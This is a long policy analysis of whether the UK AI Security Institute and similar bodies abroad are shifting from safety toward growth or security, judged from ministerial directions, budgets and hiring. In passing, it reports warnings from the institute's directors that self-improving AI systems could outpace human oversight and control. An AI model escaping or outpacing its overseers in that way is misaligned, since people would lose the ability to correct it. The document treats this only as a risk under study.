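The most binding instructions are often the hardest to see, because a minister can give them in a meeting. Outsiders usually learn of them later, from a document written for another purpose. In the February 2025 letter that explained the institute's new name, Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere. Letters to Parliament are a better source for such instructions than press releases, because ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to resign, and there is no comparable penalty for a misleading press release.

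Even a binding instruction can fail for reasons unrelated to the body's priorities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If a minister orders tests and none appear, the companies may have refused access.

### The British reorganisation of July 2026

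Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology within days. Science and innovation went to the business department, and digital services and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham did not need Parliament's approval to move the institute, because no statute had ever assigned it to a department.

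The same fact sheet announced an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Taskforce would drive the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Safety was not among the Taskforce's stated aims. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) set out its reporting lines. The Taskforce reports to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister.

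Neither announcement gave the institute a reporting line or put it under the Taskforce, although the institute and the Taskforce now share a minister. The reporting line matters because sending findings straight to the prime minister is very different from sending them through a unit judged on growth.

The fact sheet says the institute is moving to the Cabinet Office, but the press release says it is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The difference may be small in practice, since the new office includes the Cabinet Office's core functions, but an observer tracking reporting lines should record the destination as unresolved.

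The institute's own website is not a reliable guide to which department oversees it. On 30 November, four months after the reorganisation, the page hosting *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still had a footer placing the institute in the abolished science department, presumably because nobody had updated the template. Someone who relied on the footer would have missed the move, or might later date it to when the footer changed. It is safer to check which department publishes the institute's announcements, which minister answers questions about it in Parliament, and which department's accounts include its spending.

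### October 2026: a role in technical standards

*Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from April 2026 (Narayan, 2026), describes the institute's role as building an evidence base on AI risks to inform government decisions. It is a convenient baseline because Narayan, then still a junior minister in the science department, was giving the instructions six months later.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced that the institute would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". He added that it would publish that afternoon a first view of the areas most in need of progress.

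The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks are now emerging earlier, while models are still in development. It sets out the technical practices and controls that institute staff considered most urgent. The staff hoped to help establish best practice that might later feed into formal standards, and said explicitly that the institute was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

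The document appeared within hours of Narayan's speech. Staff can't have written it in that time, so Narayan was announcing a decision that somebody had already made. The institute traced the work to a speech Burnham gave at the United Nations on 22 September, in which he committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The direction therefore came at least 20 days before Narayan spoke. When an action follows a speech within hours, the date of the speech is only the latest possible date for the decision.

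The new role is a real but modest addition. Standards were not among the institute's three founding functions, although its 2025 research agenda did mention shaping international protocols. Narayan had opened his speech with the factory inspectorate of 1833, created because Parliament had passed laws that the state could not enforce. The comparison overstates the institute's power, because factory inspectors enforced the law, while the institute can only recommend good practice for companies to adopt voluntarily.

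The Cabinet Office published more directions that week. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The institute's scientists were also evaluating the latest generation of models. The next day, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) committed the British and Canadian institutes to collaborate on technical standards and explore staff exchanges.

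The work on incidents takes the institute somewhat beyond research, towards helping the state prepare for emergencies. This is partly a shift towards security, but the work concerns AI agents acting outside human control as well as attackers, and loss of control was one of the four areas in the founding paper.

### The letter of 29 November and the response

The next important document was a four-page letter that the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to the prime minister, Burnham. No 10 published it the following day under the name of the AI Security Institute (2026).

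The letter's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

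Some of this rested on the institute's own measurements of how long a cyber task AI can complete on its own. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had found this length was doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months, or more than fivefold growth a year, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

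On 30 November Burnham repeated the letter's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. He also included the directors' caveat that they "remain highly uncertain".

The letter led to several instructions, although it was not one itself. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. He offered its expertise to other governments, and to AI companies that want independent evaluation of their models. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and made AI safety a priority for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

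The Miami commitment is the most useful of these to an outsider because it specifies a product and a deadline. If the standards appear on time, the instruction had an effect on the institute's output. The offer to companies is harder to assess, since the institute was already evaluating their models and the companies remain free to decline.

A publication that follows a ministerial statement was not necessarily prompted by it. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute released its *Technical primer* (2026), on how well people can tell what an AI system is doing. The subject closely matches the first of the four principles Burnham had proposed in his statement two days earlier, that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. But the institute's staff were already working on the problem before Burnham took office, and had published a report called *Loss of Oversight* in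 May. The institute may well have influenced the prime minister, rather than the other way round.

### Closer to power, or closer to a growth agenda?

The government presents the institute's move as bringing AI closer to power. When Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords what the changes would mean for bodies such as the institute, the minister described "the elevation of AI" to the prime minister's new office, according to a column in Computer Weekly. Narayan also gained the right to attend cabinet. But the institute now sits beside a Taskforce whose job is growth, under a minister responsible for both. On another reading of the move, the institute will gradually adapt its work to the Taskforce's needs.

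The worry behind the second reading is reasonable. Suppose the institute finds a serious flaw in a model that the Taskforce wants to introduce across the public sector. The minister who receives the warning would also have to explain the delay. That could affect which tests the institute runs and how firmly it reports the results, even if nobody orders it to keep quiet.

But the conflict existed before the move. The science department was also responsible for AI adoption and growth, and in 2025 Kyle justified the institute's work partly by arguing that the country could not seize AI's opportunities without dealing with its risks. The institute therefore moved from one department with a growth agenda to another. The Taskforce may push harder for growth than the old department did, but its existence alone is weak evidence of a shift toward competitiveness.

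Being near the prime minister also helps a body less than it might seem, unless the prime minister is interested. The Government Digital Service, which put public services online, was based in the Cabinet Office. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, says the Cabinet Office's power helped the service overcome reluctant departments in its early years. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, points out that the service struggled to transform government from the Cabinet Office. They can both be right if that power was available only while somebody senior was willing to use it.

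Dunlop's larger objection was that the change would reduce focus and expertise, whatever its purpose. Narayan's responsibilities now span two departments, neither of which hosts the digital service. Ball could not tell how much of AI policy the minister would oversee day to day, and quoted a consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Computer Weekly reported that Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed Narayan's promotion but feared that work on regulation and governance would lose momentum.

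The institute shows a small sign of such disruption. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee studying AI, business and the workforce complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. This might mean that a body close to the prime minister has less time for Parliament, but confusion during a reorganisation could also explain it. A drop in output over the summer would be equally ambiguous.

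Ministers' instructions to the institute since July are better evidence of its mission than the organisation chart. They have publicly directed it to work on standards for the most capable models, incidents involving AI agents, evaluations, and help for other countries, all of which is safety or security work. If the institute had become an arm of the growth agenda, ministers would probably have publicly instructed it by now to support the rollout of AI in public services, but the published directions contain no such instruction. The "closer to power" reading therefore fits the evidence better so far.

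I would not put it more strongly than that.

Ministers choose which instructions to publicise, and an order to lend staff to the Taskforce could stay private. Events also pushed Burnham towards safety. His July priorities had little to do with technology, but in November he told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions department's services offline, and he said AI had probably assisted it.

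The letter has a similar limitation. It shows that the directors could give the prime minister an alarming judgement and that he was willing to have it published, but the judgement also supported his plans for the G20. A harder test will come when the institute has something to report that he would rather not hear, such as a serious fault in a system the government has just bought.

### Directions to the EU, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean bodies

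Outside the UK, instructions tend to pass through more intermediaries, so more time passes between a direction and an action, and the connection between them is harder to establish.

Henna Virkkunen is the commissioner responsible for the EU AI Office. In a mission letter of 17 September 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked her to develop a strategy to "boost new industrial uses of AI", and the EU treaties require commissioners to carry out the duties their president gives them. The Commission adopted the Apply AI Strategy on 8 October 2025 and opened a service desk the same day to help companies comply with the AI Act.

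This is a clear direction toward competitiveness, and action followed it. But it is poor evidence of drift at the office, whose founding decision already included competitiveness. The Commission also pressed ahead with the rules that the office enforces. When large European companies asked for a pause in July 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", and the obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August as planned. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, so an observer who followed only one of these developments would misjudge the office's direction.

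In Japan, ministerial direction comes mainly through the national AI plan, which the cabinet adopts and the ministries carry out. In the December 2025 plan, the direction to check is the expansion of the safety institute, once the new staff have had time to arrive. The broader aim of making AI easy to develop and use is nearly impossible to check, because almost any project could count toward it.

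Prime ministers have given the Japanese institute more precise instructions. On 21 December 2023, Fumio Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council that the institute would open in January 2024. It opened a few weeks late, on 14 February. The action matched the direction unusually closely, but it concerns the institute's creation, so it belongs to the baseline and cannot show a later change.

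South Korea's best-documented direction has the same limitation. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that South Korea would seek to establish a safety institute, and the science ministry opened it on 27 November. Yoon lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, set out to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. That goal could pull the institute toward competitiveness, but it applies to the whole science ministry and gives the institute no specific task. A ministry order assigning the institute's testers to help Korean companies prepare products for export would be stronger evidence of a changed mission, especially if the testers stopped other work to do it.

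Singapore's government steers its institute largely by designating it and signing agreements, since the staff work at a university. On 6 November 2024 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, signed a memorandum with Britain under which the two countries' institutes would cooperate on safety research, testing and standards. In July 2025 the two institutes each led part of an international exercise in testing AI agents. The exercise fits the memorandum, but the international network had begun joint testing earlier and would probably have continued without the memorandum. The AI Security Institute reported that the network's members were again comparing ways to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore's institute is small and has little published direction from its own minister, so these foreign partners may influence what it tests next as much as the minister does.

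## What do budget lines show?

A budget commits money, so it is stronger evidence of a government's priorities than a speech. But budgets are easy to misread, because governments announce the same money more than once, over periods of different lengths and under changing names.

### How to read a budget for drift

A minister announces a sum, a department puts a figure in its plans, parliament approves an estimate, and the accounts eventually show the outturn, which is what the department spent. The sum can shrink between these stages, so comparing an announcement from one year with an outturn from another will show changes that have nothing to do with a body's mission. A departmental memorandum on the UK Parliament website lists £40.5 million for an AI programme for which ministers had announced £42 million. The difference is an adjustment under the Barnett formula, which shares out funding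 among the nations of the UK. India's government budgeted ₹551.75 crore (a crore is 10 million) for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024–25, then cut the estimate to ₹173 crore before the year ended.

A sum that covers several years has to be divided by the number of years before it can be compared with a single year's budget. The British government's 2025 spending review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year. The £240 million total does not by itself show an increase on the £100 million that the institute's predecessor received in 2023.

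Governments also announce the same funding more than once. A later UK government press release on research funding again listed £240 million for the institute, and a reader who added the two announcements together would count £480 million. Name changes can also mislead readers. The programme in the parliamentary memorandum had changed its name from AI Exemplars to AI Frontiers, so someone tracking budget lines by name would record one programme closing and another opening.

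How a body divides its money between activities would reveal drift, but it is the hardest thing to find. The British institute's budget is a single line, and its grant programmes show only small parts of the spending. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute for research on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, partly paid for by outside backers, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute was evidently still paying for work on loss of control after its renaming. But the whole Challenge Fund, if spent in 2025–26, would have been under 8 per cent of the institute's budget for that year, and the grants don't show how it divided the rest.

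Two simple measures make budgets comparable over time:

real budget = cash budget × (prices in the baseline year ÷ prices in the current year)

AI share = the body's budget ÷ all government spending on AI in the same period

A body's real (inflation-adjusted) budget doesn't show how it spends the money. A body could keep its real budget steady while moving every tester to export promotion. General inflation is also a poor guide to the cost of testing AI, which depends on the price of computing power and on what AI companies pay engineers with the same skills.

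A safety body's share of government AI spending reflects the government's priorities more than the body's. The share falls when the government buys a supercomputer, even if the body's work hasn't changed. If the share falls while the body's budget holds steady in real terms, the government may be shifting toward competitiveness, but that alone is no reason to think the body is shifting too.

### The British institute from 2023 to 2025

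The government gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023, but this is a bad baseline for the institute's budget because it was start-up money and also had to pay for the two tasks that the institute did not inherit. The taskforce's 2024–25 funding is a better baseline. In the founding paper of November 2023, the government promised to continue that funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much.

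Two years later, DSIT (2025), the science department that then ran the institute, published clear yearly figures in its research spending plans. It allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". The department said its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending, and it kept the right to move money between years and programmes.

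That is a cut of 9 per cent in cash. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the £60 million planned for 2029–30 is worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a real cut of 16 per cent over four years. The department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same period. Only one other of the nine organisations and programmes that DSIT listed was due to have less cash in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. This was the UK's contribution to EU research programmes, which was falling partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending.

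The plan appeared eight months after Peter Kyle renamed the institute and called its work vital to national security. The new name gave reason to expect more money, but under the plan the institute would have to do the same work with less. That is evidence that the institute might become weaker, but the plan contains no sign of a change in direction.

The institute's share of AI spending depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the institute's share was 12 per cent. Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) confirms that the £2 billion covers the same four years. However, the £2 billion leaves out a lot:

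| AI spending counted | Total | Institute's £240 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2.0 billion | 12% |
| Plus the Edinburgh supercomputer, up to £750 million | £2.75 billion | 9% |
| Plus the main research funder's AI programmes, £1.6 billion | £4.35 billion | 6% |
| Plus the AI hardware package of June 2026, £1.1 billion | £5.45 billion | 4% |

The supercomputer figure comes from the law firm Pinsent Masons. The plans of the research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), come from a document reproduced by UKPOL, an archive of political texts. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) reported the hardware package. These totals probably count some money twice, because UKRI's £1.6 billion includes work it does for the science department. UKRI also spreads further AI money through the rest of its budget. The true share is therefore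 uncertain, but an observer can still track it by using the same definition each year. Otherwise, a fall from 12 per cent one year to 6 per cent the next could reflect only a change of definition.

### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a set of AI measures that reversed the planned decline. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an "additional £120 million" for the institute, to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. It was one of four security items:

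| Item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A new AI Biosecurity Lab (100); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
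| Total | 415 | |

The institute receives £120 million of the £415 million, or about 29 per cent. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports a further £206 million for other items, such as chip design, start-ups and local partnerships. This raises the total to £621 million and lowers the institute's share to 19 per cent. Labels can hide this difference, as when Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) labelled the whole package as security funding, although a third of it had other purposes.

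The list also grew within days. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Healey's Budget speech added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. With that included, the institute's share of the security money falls to 26 per cent.

Britain is shifting its AI spending toward security, but most of the new security money went to bodies other than the institute, which received a little over a quarter. This could help the institute keep its original mission, since other organisations will run the cyber defences and develop the vaccines while it goes on testing models. The institute could also lose some of its work. The new agentic unit's task is close to loss of control, one of the institute's founding subjects, and to the incident planning that ministers gave the institute in the same month. If the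 unit starts hiring the institute's specialists or taking over its tests, the institute's remit could narrow in practice while its budget grows.

#### How many years does the £120 million cover?

The period is unclear. HM Treasury did not give one when it announced the money. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports that £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute will last three years, but has no period for the £120 million. The difference is large:

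| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Yearly total, with the planned £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years is a reasonable guess for the period, because HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set capital budgets up to 2029–30, and research counts as capital. The period needs to be confirmed in the spending tables of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) before anyone can say that the institute's budget has tripled or risen by half.

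Even if the government spreads the £120 million over ten years, the institute will get more money in real terms, as long as it keeps its original £60 million a year. Its budget would then be £72 million a year, which is more than the £66 million of 2025–26 and just enough to keep up with inflation of 2 per cent until 2029–30.

That condition needs checking because the same Budget cut the capital funding that the £60 million comes from. Coe (2026) explains in *The Budget* that the government is cutting departments' capital budgets by a further 1 per cent from 2027–28 to 2029–30 to help pay for defence, on top of an earlier 1 per cent cut. If the institute bore a proportional share of both cuts, it would lose £1.2 million a year, which is very little compared with the new money. But departments can choose where to cut, and Jonathan Reynolds, the minister now responsible for science, had already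 told MPs that some of the defence money had to come from the former science department's budget. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so the figure to check is its total in that department's next plans. If the total is less than £60 million plus a year's worth of the new money, part of the "additional" sum has replaced old funding.

#### The institute and the Sovereign AI Fund

The most natural comparison for detecting a shift toward competitiveness is the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in British AI companies. It received an extra £60 million in October, half of what the institute got. Taken alone, this suggests that ministers put safety ahead of industry.

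The comparison is less favourable to the institute over a longer period. The 2025 spending review had already set aside up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs AI companies, and £240 million for the institute. If the fund is part of that sum, the totals are now up to £560 million for Sovereign AI and £360 million for the institute, and the institute's funding has risen from 48 pence to 64 pence for every pound allocated to Sovereign AI.

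Even the October figures are open to argument, because the package also contained £60 million for a Sovereign AI procurement scheme, which buys research and development from British firms. Including that money, Sovereign AI and the institute received £120 million each. It is uncertain how much of the procurement money is new, since the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a larger scheme under the same Sovereign AI programme. The two kinds of spending also differ because the government may recover what it invests in companies, perhaps with a profit, but not what it pays testers.

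I think the October package is fairly good evidence that the institute is not becoming an arm of industrial policy. Ministers could have given the £120 million to one of several industrial programmes, but they gave it to the institute, for purposes that largely match its founding functions. The stated purposes don't bind the institute for long, though, so how it spends the money will be better evidence.

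### Model credits and independence

The AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in support from AI companies, twice what the government is putting in. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits let the lab use a company's models without paying. They are contributions in kind, so an observer should not add them to public spending or treat them as cash. The lab cannot use them to hire staff, and a company sets the price of its own credits, which may cost it far less to provide than their stated value.

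The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute. It will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect disease outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, whereas the institute tests AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gift would be a much more serious problem if it went to the institute, because the companies would then be paying a large part of the costs of the body that tests their models.

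The lab's independence is still in question. Suppose its scientists discover that an OpenAI model makes it easier to design a dangerous virus. The lab would have good reason to publish the finding or at least warn the government, but it would also depend on OpenAI for a third of its resources. Its managers would be aware of that dependence even if nobody at OpenAI made a threat. A lab that builds its tools around two companies' models may also find it expensive to switch suppliers, and may end up recommending those models to the health agencies it works with.

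The government can reply that the lab needs the best models to do its job, and that paying full price for them would leave less for scientists. The lab has two main suppliers rather than one, will also work with Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research, and has £100 million of public money that should keep it running if a company withdraws. These are good points, but they depend on the terms of the companies' support. It would be most useful to know whether a company can end its support early, whether it can see or delay results before publication, and who decides what the credits pay for. The Cabinet Office has promised details of a scientific advisory committee, which would be a natural place to settle these questions.

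The arrangement also matters for the institute, because the two organisations will probably share specialists and findings on biological risk. The institute has had some corporate support too. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers of the Alignment Project, though their support was small compared with the institute's £66 million budget. If credits ever made up a large part of the institute's resources, its budget line would understate both its size and its dependence on the companies it tests.

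### The EU AI Office

Press reports put the EU AI Office's initial funding at €46.5 million, which the European Commission took from existing programmes. A July 2025 tender tells us more about the office's mission. The Commission offered contracts worth €9.08 million in total for technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered risks from general-purpose AI models: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The British budget line does not give such a breakdown. The lots show that the office was preparing to evaluate societal harms as well as security risks and loss of control.

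The EU's spending on the AI industry is far larger than its safety tender. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 came with about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI, and the Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. The safety tender is less than 1 per cent of the Apply AI money. This ratio understates safety spending, because the tender pays only for outside help and most of a regulator's costs are salaries.

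The office also helps run some of the industrial programmes, so unless its budget is broken down by unit, the total would combine grants to companies with the cost of supervising them. The amended AI Act's promise of "adequate resources" will mean little until the EU's annual budget specifies an amount.

### India and Singapore

India published a budget breakdown for its AI programme before it had a safety institute. In March 2024, the cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, including ₹4,563 crore (44 per cent) for computing and ₹20.46 crore (0.2 per cent) for "Safe and Trusted AI". The government later placed the institute under that part of the programme.

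These figures show how little weight safety had in the original plan, but they cannot show drift because they are the baseline for measuring it. They are also an unreliable guide to the institute's own budget, since the safety money also had to pay for research projects on subjects such as bias, and the institute's member institutions may contribute staff and equipment from their own funds. A later breakdown under the same headings would be more useful, especially if the safety line had grown faster than the programme as a whole.

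Singapore's Digital Trust Centre began in 2022 with S$50 million from the national research foundation and the media and technology regulator. In its 2024 budget, the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, talent and industry. The S$50 million is about 5 per cent of that, but this share doesn't measure safety spending, because the money came two years before the centre became the country's AI safety institute. An observer would need a figure for the safety work alone to know whether the new role brought new money.

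### Bodies inside larger hosts

The same difficulty affects the Japanese, South Korean and French bodies, which all depend on larger organisations. In South Korea, the relevant figure is the institute's own allocation within ETRI. In Japan, it is the part of IPA's funding that goes to the safety institute's secretariat, plus whatever the participating ministries spend on the institute's projects. In France, INESIA's four member organisations would bear the cost of its work.

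The host's total budget is no substitute, because it can change for reasons unrelated to AI safety. ETRI's could double because of a project on computer chips, and ANSSI's could rise after a wave of ordinary cyberattacks. Without a separate figure for the safety work, an observer cannot tell whether the body has grown or shrunk, or calculate its share of AI spending. The lack of such a figure does not mean that the body is short of resources, since borrowed staff and laboratories can do a lot of work that never appears under its name.

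Spending on industry is much easier to find, but it is only half of the comparison and doesn't support conclusions on its own. South Korea's government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the 3.3 trillion of the year before. Japan's government promised in November 2024 to put at least ¥10 trillion of public support into chips and AI by fiscal 2030. France's best-known figure, the €109 billion that President Macron announced in February 2025, is mostly private investment and does not belong in a comparison of public budgets.

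The increase in Korea's AI spending would cut the safety institute's share by two-thirds if the institute's own budget stayed the same. Its researchers could still be running the same tests with the same equipment.

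## What do hiring and leadership show?

A job advertisement often shows what subject a new employee will work on, which a budget line does not. It is also among the earliest public signs of a new priority. Managers have to get a post approved and advertise it before they can interview anyone, and the person they choose may then wait months for security clearance before starting to design tests. A publication comes later still, perhaps a year or more after the advertisement, and secret work may never produce one.

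In January 2024, eleven weeks after its launch, the AI Safety Institute was advertising for someone to lead its evaluations of loss of control. The advert gave the team two subjects to start with: whether AI can copy itself and adapt without help, and "uncontrolled self-improvement". The concern was therefore not new when it appeared in the directors' letter to Burnham in November 2026, almost three years later.

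A job advert is only a statement of intent, and it costs little to publish. A filled post is stronger evidence because the body is then paying a salary. An advert that reappears every few months may just mean that nobody suitable applied.

### How to code job adverts

1. Save each advert on the day it appears, with its full text, deadline, salary and number of posts. Bodies tend to take adverts down when they close. The AI Safety Institute jobs page on GOV.UK, for example, now lists no jobs and only points to another website. The ten adverts of January 2024 survive because a news service copied them.
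2. Remove duplicates. The same vacancy often appears on several job boards, and a vacancy that the body advertises twice counts once.
3. Give each post one subject: loss of control, cyber, biological and chemical risk, crime, societal harms, standards or adoption. Put general engineering, management and support posts in a separate group. Code the description of the team's work and ignore the introduction. In one undated advert, AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, the introduction mentions cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, societal disruption and loss of control, so a coder who relied on it would find four subjects in one job.
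4. Ask a second person to code the same adverts without seeing the first set of codes. If the two keep disagreeing about a category, its definition is too vague.
5. Work out each subject's share for each year, and publish the raw counts beside it:

   share = posts on the subject ÷ all posts with an identifiable subject

6. Check the shares against people who come and go without an advert:

   change in a team = posts filled + arrivals on loan or transfer − departures

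The last step matters because job adverts show only hiring. If a body advertises five posts on loss of control in a year when eight specialists leave, its team is shrinking even though the adverts suggest growth. Departures are harder to find than vacancies, but staff often announce them on LinkedIn, and their names stop appearing in the author lists of the body's papers.

### A small example from the UK

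Eight later adverts from the AI Security Institute can be dated at least to the month. Three are from October 2025: *Research Scientist - Chem Bio*, *Research Scientist - Strategic Awareness* and *Research Scientist - Safeguards*. *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* was online in December, and *Red Team (Misuse)*, for a team that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, was online in February 2026. *Model Transparency* closed in June, and *Control Red Team* and *Misuse Red Team* closed on 30 September.

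| Subject | January 2024 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 2 |
| Cyber | 1 | 0 |
| Biological and chemical risk | 0 | 1 |
| Crime | 0 | 0 |
| Societal harms | 0 | 1 |
| Standards | 0 | 0 |
| Adoption | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards against misuse in general | 1 | 3 |
| General, engineering or support | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Classifying even this small set required some debatable choices. Work on safeguards fits none of the seven subjects, so it has its own row. *Open Source Technical Safeguards* is under societal harms because the post was in the Societal Resilience team. *Model Transparency* is under loss of control, assuming the team studies whether people can see what a model is doing. Someone else could classify both posts differently, which would halve one row and empty another.

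The table doesn't show a trend, because the first column is a batch of posts that the institute advertised together and the second is whatever happened to survive on job boards over a year. The AI Security Institute had plainly not given up cyber in 2026, when its home page featured a new comparison of how well open and closed models carry out cyberattacks. Yet in the table, cyber falls from one of three posts with an identifiable subject to none of seven.

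The absence of crime and adoption posts from the eight adverts is also weak evidence. If a tenth of the institute's posts were in crime, a random sample of eight would miss them all 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), and an observer would need 29 adverts to bring that below 5 per cent. A larger change would be easier to detect. If a quarter of posts were about adoption, a random eight would miss them only 10 per cent of the time. Both calculations assume a random sample, which these eight adverts are not.

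A single job advert can show that a body still works on a subject, but not how much work it does. Ten months after ministers dropped bias from its remit, the institute advertised a Societal Resilience post, offering about £115,000 for a researcher in a team that studies how advanced AI affects people and society. The advert is consistent with the 2025 research agenda, which kept some societal harms, and is firmer evidence than the agenda because it offered a salary.

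### The British institute's staff and leaders

Britain's AI Security Institute grew quickly after its renaming. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By October 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

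The rise in technical staff from 90 to more than 100 may understate the growth, since "over 100" is only a minimum. The count also combines different kinds of work, including both testing models for hacking skills and studying bias. The technical share of staff, 36 per cent in August 2025, would be worth tracking, but calculating it requires a total headcount from the same date as the technical count.

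The criminal misuse team that ministers announced in February 2025 is the clearest staffing change towards security. It was to work jointly with the Home Office, which could lend it officials without advertising posts, so the zero in the table is weak evidence of the team's size. A parliamentary question or freedom of information request for each team's headcount would settle that. Until then, the team is good evidence that the institute added crime to its work, but not of how much other work it displaced.

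Leadership changes are easier to see than changes in teams, and easier to over-interpret. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time jobs and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit that ministers set up to pursue growth. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives "personal circumstances" as the reason. Leung also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

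The move is weak evidence that the growth agenda has absorbed one of the institute's founders. People leave demanding jobs for personal reasons about as often whether or not their organisation has changed its mission, and Leung stayed on in a senior role. The adviser's job already covered economic growth, and Narayan credited Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. If anything, a security adviser gives the Taskforce a safety specialist it would otherwise lack.

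The institute lost a full-time technical leader while its workload was growing. The successor's background will be more informative than the departure. Appointing a researcher from an AI company's safety team would suggest continuity, while appointing a cyber specialist from an intelligence agency would be modest evidence of a shift toward security. Appointing someone who had run AI adoption programmes would be surprising and worth investigating. Observers should write down these expectations before the appointment, because almost any career can look significant afterwards.

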